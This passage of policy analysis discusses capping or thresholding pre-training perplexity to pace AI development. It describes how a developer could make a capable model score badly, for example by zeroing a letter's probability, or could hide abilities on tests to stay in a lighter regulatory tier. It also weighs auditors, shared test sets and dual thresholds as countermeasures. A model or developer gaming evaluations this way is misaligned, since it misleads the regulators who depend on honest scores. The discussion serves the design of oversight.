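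Capability limits reverse the usual incentive, because a developer that wants to stay below one needs a bad score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a bad score doesn't prove a model is weak. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. That trick would be easy to notice, but less obvious ones may exist, so they want skilled auditors to inspect the training methods and data. They also think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set. This would help with another problem Kaplan raises, that companies' results can't be compared because each measures loss on its own code.

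Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a start. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the best estimate so far of what it would miss, using models whose parameters anyone can download. At constant perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open weight models. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which is uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

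The flaws matter less if perplexity only triggers disclosure, because a threshold set too low would then lead to an unnecessary report, whereas a cap set too low could stop useful research. Perplexity also reflects efficiency gains in pretraining that a compute count does not capture. A law could keep the compute threshold and add a second one based on scores from a shared set of tests, covering both prediction and finished work. The heavier duties would apply to any model that crosses either threshold. To stay in the lighter tier, a developer would have to keep its compute low and hide the model's abilities on every test.
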